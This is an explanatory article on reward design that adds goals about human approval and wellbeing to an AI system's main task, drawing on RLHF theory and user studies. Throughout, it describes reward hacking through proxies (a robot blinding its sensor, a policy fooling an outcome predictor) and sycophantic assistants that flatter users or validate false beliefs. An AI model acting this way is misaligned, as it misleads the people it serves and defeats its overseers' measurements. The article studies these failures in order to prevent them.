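# Rewards that combine a main goal with constraints on human preferences and wellbeing

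## What it means to give an AI system a main goal and goals about people

Many AI systems are trained to increase a reward, a number that scores their behavior. The simplest reward covers a single task, such as moving boxes for a robot or answering questions for a chatbot. A designer can also add scores for what people want, how they act, or how well their lives go over time. The system then has a main goal, which is the task it exists to do, and one or more human goals. Research on these combined rewards draws on reinforcement learning theory, language model training, and studies of people who use chatbots. Its central question is whether adding goals about people fixes the problems of a single goal or creates new ones.

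### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which the system observes its surroundings and chooses an action, the surroundings change in response, and a reward function scores the result. The system's policy is how it chooses an action in each situation, and early in training it may be little better than guesswork. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy a great many times, making actions that led to high reward more likely. The designer's intentions affect the policy only to the extent that the reward reflects them.

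Some actions pay off late, so the algorithm usually aims at the return, which is the total reward from the present step onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor, between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. An action's outcome depends partly on chance, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes under a given policy. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so training favours the quicker route. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the overview calls such an agent "myopic".

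For many tasks nobody can write the reward down. There is no formula for a good answer to a question about a failing friendship. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning the reward from people's judgements. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, treats each choice as noisy evidence about a hidden score r. A widely used assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

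P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers then train a reward model, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. They often start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model then scores the policy's responses in place of the raters, and training adjusts the policy to raise those scores.

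So the policy learns from a prediction of people's approval rather than from the approval itself. The comparisons also fix only the differences between scores, because adding ten points to every response's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two replies without indicating whether either is good enough.

### Why the task alone falls short

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is even slightly faster, because the reward has no term for the vase. *Be Considerate* (2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills the customers who stand between it and the counter. Both robots do harm without malice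 because their rewards cover only the task.

Subtracting points for breaking the vase protects only that vase. A room holds many other things a robot could damage, and a person's life holds many more that an adviser could damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) presents a formal model of this difficulty, in which a person's utility depends on a long list of attributes of the world, and limits of engineering and human thought make it intractable to give the robot the complete list. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This describes the aim well but leaves open how to express it as a number.

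Designers can also choose the right goal but measure it badly. They rarely observe what they care about directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a thumbs-up for a good answer. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it detects no mess. It could earn the same reward with less work by switching off its own vision instead of cleaning the office.

Approval is the most important proxy for language models. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) grants that it works well when a rater can judge success immediately, such as by checking whether code runs or an answer followed the instructions. It works much less well when people ask about relationships or hard decisions, because the reply they enjoy is often different from the reply that helps them. Training on approval then favours sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that the facts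 or the user's interests do not support. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider fault "alignment myopia", the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time.

A larger discount factor does not fix this short-sightedness. If a rater judges each reply as soon as it appears, there is no later reward for the formula to discount, such as one based on the exam a month later. Someone has to measure how the person fared. Anderson and colleagues add that such measurements are late, sparse and noisy, and that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful.

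The evidence so far shows that what people approve of can differ from what benefits them later, but not how often this happens. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily took personal advice from assistants and that their wellbeing did not improve. Neither finding isolates the reward as the cause. Denton and colleagues say that training for approval is one contributor among several, and they report signs that carefully designed AI can support learning. The case for adding goals about people rests more on the reasoning behind the vase and thumbs-up examples than on measured harm.

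### An assistant with three goals

An assistant that helps with study and gives life advice might have the main goal of completing the user's task. Its two human goals might be that the user approves of how it does the task and that the user's wellbeing does not fall. Wellbeing here means how well the person's life goes over time, not how pleased they are at the end of the conversation. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an athlete in the gym, who may be in real discomfort and still be better off for it.

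The approval goal is to increase approval, while the wellbeing goal sets a minimum. The wellbeing goal is therefore a constraint, meaning that a score must stay above (or below) a set threshold even if crossing it would help the main goal. For example, a better essay does not make up for leaving the student worse off. "Human goal" refers to a goal's subject and "constraint" to its form, so a human goal may or may not be a constraint. Setting a minimum also requires a baseline, such as how the user was doing before using the assistant. Comparisons between pairs of replies do not provide one because they determine only the differences between the replies' scores.

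The three goals often call for the same behaviour. When a student who is stuck on a proof asks for an explanation, a clear one completes the task, pleases the student and improves their understanding. But if the same student asks for a whole essay due in the morning, writing it completes the task and will very likely earn approval, yet may leave the student with what Denton and colleagues call a false sense of competence and an exam still to take. This is a specification conflict, a term for any case in which two stated goals, or a goal and its proxy, call for different behaviour.

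### Three kinds of conflict

In a trade-off, both goals are sound and well measured, but the system cannot fully meet both. The student with the deadline can have a finished essay tonight or the practice of writing one. An outline and some comments on a draft would give a little of each. Better measurement would not remove the choice, so someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "alignment tax" for a larger-scale version of this trade-off, in which maximising safety degrades the model's helpfulness or general reasoning when safety and helpfulness conflict within one summed objective.

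A proxy gap is a difference between a goal and the measure used for it. For example, a designer wants users to approve of how an assistant works after they have reflected and know the facts, but the training data contain thumbs-up clicks from the first few seconds. A policy can get more clicks by praising users, which may not increase their considered approval. Balancing this goal against others doesn't fix the problem, and giving it more weight makes the problem worse because the weight applies to the clicks. The designer needs to find a better measure or optimize less strongly for the current one.

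Developers often put human goals into words, as instructions for raters or for the model itself, and these written rules can contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires the assistant always to defer to the user's choices about their own life, and another requires it always to challenge a plan likely to harm the user. If a user announces a harmful plan, no reply can obey both. Scores allow a compromise because they come in degrees, but a rule that says "always" is either kept or broken. Developers can resolve the contradiction by editing the text to rank the rules or state when each applies. Anderson and colleagues suggest a version of the second approach, in which users choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along, or a coach that pushes back. The rule to defer would then suit the concierge role, and the rule to challenge would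 suit the coach role.

A trade-off, a proxy gap, or conflicting rules can each lead an assistant to tell a student that a weak essay is excellent. Perhaps the designer measured both approval and learning well but gave learning too little weight. Perhaps the designer used clicks to measure approval, and flattery earned clicks. Or the raters' instructions may have required both encouragement and frankness without setting a priority between them. A useful check is to ask whether perfect measurement would fix the problem. It would close a proxy gap, but it would not change a trade-off or resolve a conflict between two rules.

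### Where the idea came from

An early form of the two-part reward comes from work on low-impact agents, systems meant to do a job and change little else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that sound harmless. A sufficiently powerful system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or rid a patient of cancer by killing her. The standard remedy adds safety clauses to the goal, and the list of clauses has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose

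U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures how far the world departs from one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ sets how heavily that departure counts. They want u to have an upper limit and R to have none, so that success at the task cannot pay for an enormous impact.

This already combines a main goal with a second goal, though the second is hardly about people. To measure impact, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking a vast number of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, that are varied enough to make large changes hard to hide. A penalty on impact doesn't reward the system for finding out what a user wants. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also describe a formal definition of low impact as still elusive.

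Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for keeping AI beneficial and found that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued that the usual approach, which picks the action with the highest expected value of one number, gives too little support for this. They proposed using a vector, a list with one score for each goal, and a non-linear rule for choosing actions based on those scores. For the study assistant, the list would hold separate scores for the task, approval and wellbeing, so a fall in wellbeing would stay visible even while the other two rose.

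It is hard to deny that aligning AI with people involves several goals. Vamplew and Foale (2021) go further and argue that a single number is not enough to align AI, which others dispute. Even so, practice has moved toward using several scores. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, lists language models trained on separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one project that balanced 19 objectives.

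A designer who accepts more than one goal works in roughly this order. They first decide what the human goals measure and whose lives they cover, since a system also affects people who never use it. Next, they choose a safeguard against a system that scores well by changing what people want. They then choose a rule for combining the scores, set the weights and thresholds, and train the system. Finally, they look for conflicts among the goals and test the finished system, and the results may lead them to revise any earlier decision.

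## Choosing what the goals about people should measure

A goal about people enters training as a number, so a designer has to decide what to record about people and when. For the study assistant, the designer could record a click after each reply, the student's account of what they want, what the student does next, a judgement after the exam, or a questionnaire about life as a whole. These measures differ in cost and in the idea of a good life they are based on.

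*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of wellbeing into four families. Hedonic theories equate wellbeing with pleasure and satisfaction. Conative theories equate it with getting what one wants, including what one would want on reflection. In objective-list theories, certain things, such as friendship and understanding, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or desire them. Perfectionist theories base wellbeing on the exercise of virtues and human capacities. A thumbs-up is some evidence of pleasure and a choice is some evidence of desire, but neither is much evidence that a student understands more than before.

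### Approval in the moment

Approval is the easiest thing to record. A developer can collect millions of clicks or raters' choices, each attached to a single reply. But people give their approval before they have acted on the reply, so it can reflect only how the reply reads and what they expect to come of it.

The best experimental evidence that this can go wrong comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 language models on 11,587 prompts and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

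They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which crowd opinion put them at fault, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. One of these also varied the warmth of the wording, and the other varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set to endorse or criticise their conduct. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on a 7-point scale.

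| Outcome | Imagined dispute, wording varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live chat, real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

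People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise, so a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour endorsement. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Warm wording and the AI label made no significant difference to how people judged themselves.

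The evidence that people prefer endorsement is stronger than the evidence that it harms them. The preference appeared in all three designs. The harm was measured by intentions that people stated shortly after reading, and "dependence" in the title means how likely people said they were to come back after one encounter. There was no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflicts judged who was right, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

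Data from ordinary use partly support this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumb up or down. A classifier flagged conversations in which Claude could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting a break-up message. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average, and also did so when the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when the transcript contained signs, often including regret, that a user had acted against their own values or judgement. Ratings can therefore reflect harm, but only if the user notices it before rating the conversation.

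Training also uses signals other than raw clicks. The same researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such distortion, then used a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither favored them, as users did, nor corrected the problem.

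### Stated preferences and choices

A designer can instead ask people what they want. The student might say at the start of term that the assistant should never write an essay for them. This takes only one question, which the student answers when no deadline is near. The answer can capture a second-order desire, meaning a desire about which of one's desires should take priority. But the answer is general and can become outdated. Laukkonen and colleagues describe preferences as changing with social setting, stage of life and technology. The answer also doesn't settle what to do when the student asks for the whole essay at midnight, because that request is a stated preference too.

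Choices seem to be firmer evidence than what people say, because acting takes more effort than talking. Companies already log who returns and who buys. It is harder to observe whether someone followed advice, and finding out usually means asking them later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this in a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The advice came in eight versions, which differed in how much the prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for concrete steps, and whether the model was given the participant's personal details.

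Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. The advice groups did not show a matching gain in wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on matters such as depression, sleep and mood, into one score and measured how it changed from before the chat. On this measure, the advice groups were 0.09 below the hobby group immediately after the chat (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03) and 0.02 below it at follow-up (−0.07 to 0.04), which is consistent with no difference.

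A reward for followed advice would have counted these conversations as a clear success. At follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11, but the gap in the hobby group was 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who are ready to change something may be people who take advice and who would feel better whether or not they took it.

The trial supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It had no group without a chatbot, so it shows only that personal advice did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies. It covered a single conversation, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. A broad wellbeing score may also miss a small benefit, such as a better job application. Advice can be good by other standards. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* found that experts ranked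 advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit. People are also selective about the advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with poor justifications.

### Judgement in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the trouble with approval to prediction. Someone who rates advice on the spot is guessing how things will turn out, and the advice has just influenced the guess. If U is the value of an outcome to the user, the two kinds of rating are roughly

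rating now = average of U over the outcomes the user expects after the chat

rating in hindsight = average of U over the outcomes that follow from what the user does

A sales assistant can raise its immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because a false claim leads to a bad purchase, which lowers the score. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays a user who talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a model of the world generates the likely consequence. An evaluator gives a rating only after that. The predicted consequence does not depend on what the assistant claimed about the product.

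In a test with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios, buyers asked a chatbot which product met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight. At first, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and was 3.71 for the other. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

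Buyers in the experiment learned within minutes whether their television had 8K resolution. A decision to leave a partner has no such test, and a simulator's guess about it may be poor. Hindsight also misses some mistakes. People in the experiment who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether they had passed up something good. People also don't regret errors they never discover. *Who's in Charge?* found that most users who had taken real steps because of false beliefs that Claude had validated went on believing them.

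### Wellbeing questionnaires

The most direct approach is to ask people how their lives are going. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", each rated from 1 to 7. According to *Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory*, its developers started with 48 items and dropped those that fitted the common factor poorly or duplicated others. Totals run from 5 to 35. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* gives the usual interpretation, with 5 to 9 meaning extremely dissatisfied and 31 to 35 extremely satisfied. The PERMA Profiler scores positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment separately, so a designer can see relationships decline while accomplishment rises, which a single total would hide.

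The questions take a few minutes to answer, but someone has to reach the same people again weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and raised the rate to £18 for the second, and about 95% returned. A company that emails unpaid users can expect far fewer replies, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

These instruments also respond slowly. One statement on the life satisfaction scale is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." A month of good tutoring will hardly change someone's response to it, and a divorce or a new job will change it much more. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore suggest quicker markers, such as a change in the user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others right after a conversation. They also suggest checking whether the assistant helps someone finish a task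 while building the skill to do it alone. For the study assistant, that could mean setting a similar problem the next day for the student to solve without the assistant. This test is still a proxy, and its link to later wellbeing needs separate evidence.

### Horizon, people and role

Anderson and colleagues divide the design of a wellbeing goal into three choices, When, Who and How. For When, they would measure clarity, regret and progress toward the user's goals days or weeks later, and judge the course of a conversation instead of isolated replies. A longer time horizon brings the measure closer to what matters, but it also lets more of the rest of the person's life affect the result. The right horizon probably depends on the problem, so it could be the exam date for a student or the end of the return period for a shopper.

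Designers have to choose whose interests count because the person who clicks is often not the only one affected. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, the other party to the quarrel never rated anything. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to other people, damage to shared facts, and differences in which groups get affirmed or challenged. Designers can't detect those group differences from a single user's record, so they have to compare records across groups.

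Whether a reply should score well depends on the role the user has chosen for the assistant. Questioning the user's plan is appropriate for the coach but a nuisance from the concierge, so a measure of good behaviour needs to take the role into account. It may also need to reflect whether that role is still suitable. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people who told a chatbot about lost sleep and growing distress while it continued to act as an enthusiastic collaborator.

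Some developers might prefer to leave the reward alone and write the coaching role into the product's instructions. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model's training for approval will keep working against such instructions. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues slightly supports this. Prompts that stressed safety did not improve wellbeing or reduce how often the model generated potentially harmful advice, though the trial did not test a coaching prompt.

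### Crediting one reply for a later outcome

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the comforting answer is that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is fine on its own, but repeating it over weeks can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. A reward that scores each turn separately will never penalize that delay.

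Suppose the developer does manage to ask this user, three months later, how much they regret. The answer is a single number covering perhaps 200 replies. A simple learning algorithm would make all 200 more likely or all 200 less likely, so if the user regrets a lot, one frank reply in the second week would be penalized as much as the soothing ones around it. Such errors average out over enough conversations, but more are needed when the conversations are longer and when more else has happened to the users in the meantime. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals that address it, with different drawbacks.

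The easiest measure to collect is a set of behavioural markers that a rater or a model can score on every turn. The markers are whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too early, invites them to consider the other person's view, and offers sympathy without endorsing their interpretation. A reply that acknowledged how hard the waiting is and asked what the user would take as a sign either way would score well. Cheng and colleagues found some support for the marker about perspective. Replies that endorsed the user mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and people who read them were less willing to make amends. That analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that the missing perspective caused the reluctance. Psychologists would still have to check the markers against later outcomes, and a policy under training could learn to produce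 the right phrases without the substance.

A more expensive signal comes from a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will turn out. Anderson and colleagues suggest using its predictions to fill in the long gaps between real outcomes, by a method called potential-based shaping. If Φ is the predicted outcome, each reply earns the change it makes in the prediction:

extra reward = γΦ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)

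In an example with γ = 1, Φ is the predicted chance that the user will later report greater clarity, and it starts at 0.40. A soothing reply lowers it to 0.35 and earns −0.05, and a searching question then raises it to 0.50 and earns +0.15. When the conversation ends, the method sets Φ to zero, which subtracts 0.50, and adds the reward for the real outcome. If the user reports greater clarity, that reward is 1, so the last step earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The total is 0.60, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction, and any other route to the same outcome would give the same total. The method therefore gives feedback on individual replies while the best policy is still the one with the best real outcomes.

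This also protects against a policy that learns to fool the predictor, because the final step subtracts any reward that came from overly optimistic predictions. The protection works only if the developer collects the real outcome. If the developer saves money by rewarding the prediction alone, the policy can exploit the predictor like any other proxy. Anderson and colleagues also note that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specification, so someone must still choose what to predict, in this case clarity.

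Comparing whole conversations directly is the most demanding method. The developer gathers outcomes over time and trains the system to prefer conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity, without having to work out how much each reply contributed. Ordinary raters can compare two replies to the same request, but one person cannot experience the outcomes of two different conversations over the same three months. The comparison is therefore usually between different people, one of whom may have had a kinder partner. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant removes the resulting bias, though much of the noise remains. The simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues use avoid the wait, but the developer has to trust the simulator.

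### Paternalism, contested values, privacy and noise

An assistant that aims at people's wellbeing might override what they want, or lecture them. To avoid this, Anderson and colleagues propose that users should opt in to the wellbeing mode, choose the role, see a short reason for any pushback, and remain free to overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar distinction between "consented guidance", in which a user authorises help with their own higher aims, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the aims.

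This reply mostly succeeds for an adult who knowingly chooses the mode. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want audits of those too. The larger problem is that the people who would gain most from pushback may be the least likely to ask for it, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer responses that endorse them. Also, if users can overrule the wellbeing goal, it is no longer a strict constraint. That seems right for an essay but is harder to defend in an acute crisis, where *Who's in Charge?* would put immediate safety ahead of the user's empowerment.

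People also disagree about what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues argue that a wellbeing mode need not enforce one doctrine, provided that its provider states what it optimises and lets outsiders audit it. Laukkonen and colleagues go further and propose that users and communities choose the aims themselves. Disclosure would improve on current practice, since training on approval also relies on a view of what is good for people, which is seldom stated. But disclosure doesn't settle the disagreement. The life satisfaction scale lets respondents apply their own standards, and so favours the contented over the ambitious. The PERMA Profiler fixes five components in advance, and a designer who combines them has to decide how much weight to give each. Letting users choose the measure handles disagreement between them reasonably well, but it helps less when pursuing one person's measure affects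 someone else.

Tracking how people fare over months could easily become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues call for outcome signals that are voluntary, minimal and privacy-preserving. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can shape people's lives without any audit. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it does not make follow-up safe. *Who's in Charge?* protected users by having models classify conversations and summarise them in clusters. However, its method examined conversations one at a time and could not follow a person across them, which a wellbeing measure requires. Luettgau and colleagues did follow people, with written consent, payment and secure storage. Consenting panels like theirs look workable for evaluation, but continuous training on outcomes would mean keeping people's conversations linked to later reports about their lives. Anderson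 and colleagues do not explain how to do that privately at scale.

The remaining objection is that the measurements are too noisy to use. *Bull's-Eye for Athletes (BEA)* reports that the life satisfaction scale initially showed a correlation of 0.82 between repeated measurements of the same people. Single questions are less stable, and *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* reports coefficients of 0.55 to 0.58 for them over four occasions. Even at 0.82, a person's score typically shifts between two measurements by about √(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 0.6 of the standard deviation, the usual spread between people. If a new version of an assistant raised life satisfaction by a twentieth of that spread, then by a standard calculation a trial would need about 2,300 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

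A provider with millions of users could run such a trial and compare two versions of an assistant despite the noise, but the scale is too noisy to judge a single reply. Anderson and colleagues allow for this by proposing follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only after validation, and they recommend the established questionnaires for whole studies. Their approach therefore works for evaluation, but training will have to rely on quicker signals, and researchers have not yet established how those signals relate to wellbeing.

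## Counting the effects on people outside the task

The measures described so far depend on people whom a developer can ask or observe. But if the study assistant writes essays for half a class, the other half may get lower marks on a curve, and nobody asks them to rate the assistant. The developer does not know these people or what they want, but a reward can still include them by using a range of guesses about their preferences.

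### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

*Be Considerate*, by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and three colleagues, gives a direct way to do this. An agent, meaning the system that is learning, does its task and stops. Other people then use the same space in their usual ways. The agent earns reward for its own task at every step. At the last step it also earns reward for how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind:

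reward at each earlier step = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)

reward at the last step = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s is the state of the world before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The agent's reward for its own task is r₁, γ is the discount factor, and F(s′) stands for other people's prospects in the final state. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own task and other people's prospects, respectively, and the agent ignores whichever one has a coefficient of 0.

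The unknown preferences enter through F. A value function V gives the return that someone can expect from any given state. The designer lists possible value functions, gives each a probability P(V), and takes the average:

F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The list can hold one function for each person, several guesses about a single person, or a mixture. The designer therefore needs a plausible range of things people might value, but does not need to know how many people will turn up or what each of them wants.

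Suppose an agent has borrowed a shared key. Returning it lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises others' expected reward by 5. If α₁ is 1 and there is no discounting, returning the key changes the total reward by 5α₂ − 2, so the agent returns it only if α₂ is above 0.4. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will need the key, others' expected gain falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.8.

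### Average, worst case and harm only

In an average, one person's gain can offset another's loss, so *Be Considerate* offers other definitions of F. In an invented example, Ana and Ben will use a workshop after the agent, and each has one value function with probability ½. If the agent leaves the tools in place, each has an expected return of 10. If it moves them to Ben's bench, Ana's expected return is 6 and Ben's is 18. In the table, s₀ is the state before the agent acts.

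| Version | F(s′) | Tools left | Tools moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | 10 | 12 |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) with P(V) above 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Harm only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | 10 | 8 |

The average favours moving the tools, and the other two favour leaving them. Another version is based on the worst-off person. It averages the guesses about each person, multiplies each average by that person's coefficient, and takes the lowest result. This differs from the worst case when a guess is extreme but unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that Ana has a severe allergy, the worst-case version may depend on that possibility alone, while the worst-off version gives it a weight of 1%.

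The harm-only version caps each value at its starting level, so Ben's gain from 10 to 18 adds nothing to the agent's reward. But harm to Ana can still be offset. The cap applies to each value function, and *Be Considerate* allows one function to combine several people. If one function averaged Ana's and Ben's returns, it would rise from 10 to 12 and be capped at 10, so the reward would not reflect Ana's loss. Even with separate functions, the agent could harm Ana in one way and help her just enough in another to bring her value back to 10.

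The harm-only version is a penalty rather than a constraint, because the agent's own gains can also outweigh the harm. Moving the tools lowers F by 2, so with both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent would move them if doing so raised the reward from its own task by more than 2.

### Experiments in small simulated worlds

The experiments use gridworlds, which are small simulated maps where an agent moves from square to square. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* includes a shared kitchen in which each action carries a penalty of 1 and both coefficients are 1. The paper compares three rewards. The first covers only the agent's task. The second, based on work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, adds the next user's prospects but calculates them as if that user had the agent's abilities. The third uses the next user's actual abilities. Each table cell gives the extra steps for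 the agent, then for the next user.

| Scenario | Task only | Next user assumed to be like the agent | Next user's actual abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: closing the fridge | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: cleaning up an allergen | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: putting the shaker back | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

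The peanut and salt scenarios show why it matters whose abilities the reward takes into account. An agent without allergies wipes the kitchen but does not disinfect it, so a user with an allergy cannot cook. A tall agent may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter user needs an extra step to get it.

A second world tests the effect of changing α₂. Two agents, one after the other, must collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, and then build a box. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key. With a small positive α₂, it returns the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent, although leaving extra wood lowers its own reward by 12, and the average reward of the two agents falls. This follows from the formula, because when α₂ is above α₁, a point for someone else counts for more than a point for the agent, so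 the agent will give up more points than the other gains.

The original version of the paper also lets both agents act at once and adds the other agent's reward at every step. If the coefficient α₂ is below about 0.011, the first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Above that value, the first agent returns the key, and the scores are −25 and −33. The threshold is 1/90 because returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90. Once α₂ passes 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. The total is −58 in both cases, so raising α₂ above 1 only changes which agent waits.

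When each person has a separate coefficient, a large weight on one person's feelings can make someone else worse off. In one map, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent walks through the garden when the owner's coefficient is 0 and goes around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the agent counts each crossing as a loss of 200, so it takes a loss of 50 to put up a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route as well.

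These results show that the reward produces considerate behaviour when its information about other people is correct. In most of the experiments, the agent knew the next user's value function for certain. *Be Considerate* suggests that a designer could estimate value functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but does not try this, and warns that a wrong estimate could reward harmful behaviour. The garden owner's loss of 20 is also meaningful only if it is in the same units as everyone else's returns, and there is no natural common unit for different people's gains and losses.

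In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) apply the same reward to groups whose values differ. They suggest giving larger coefficients to groups with lower expected returns, or having each group choose a single value function by vote. They report no new experiments, so these rules are still untested.

### Why the agent may avoid finishing

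In these worlds each step gives a reward of −1, so someone who needs 20 more steps to finish a task has a value of −20. The agent receives that number, multiplied by α₂, only when it stops. If it can wait without a penalty, it does better by never stopping, even if it has harmed nobody. A chatbot that lost points for a user's regret only when the conversation ended would have a similar incentive to prolong it.

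*Be Considerate* proves that the agent will finish if three conditions hold: rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), the agent's own reward is negative at every step before the end, and at least one policy is certain to reach an end state from any starting state. Any policy that might go on forever then has an expected return of minus infinity from some state, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite return and so is always better. The weight on the agent's own reward, α₁, must also be above 0, because otherwise the agent's delays would not lower its return through its own reward.

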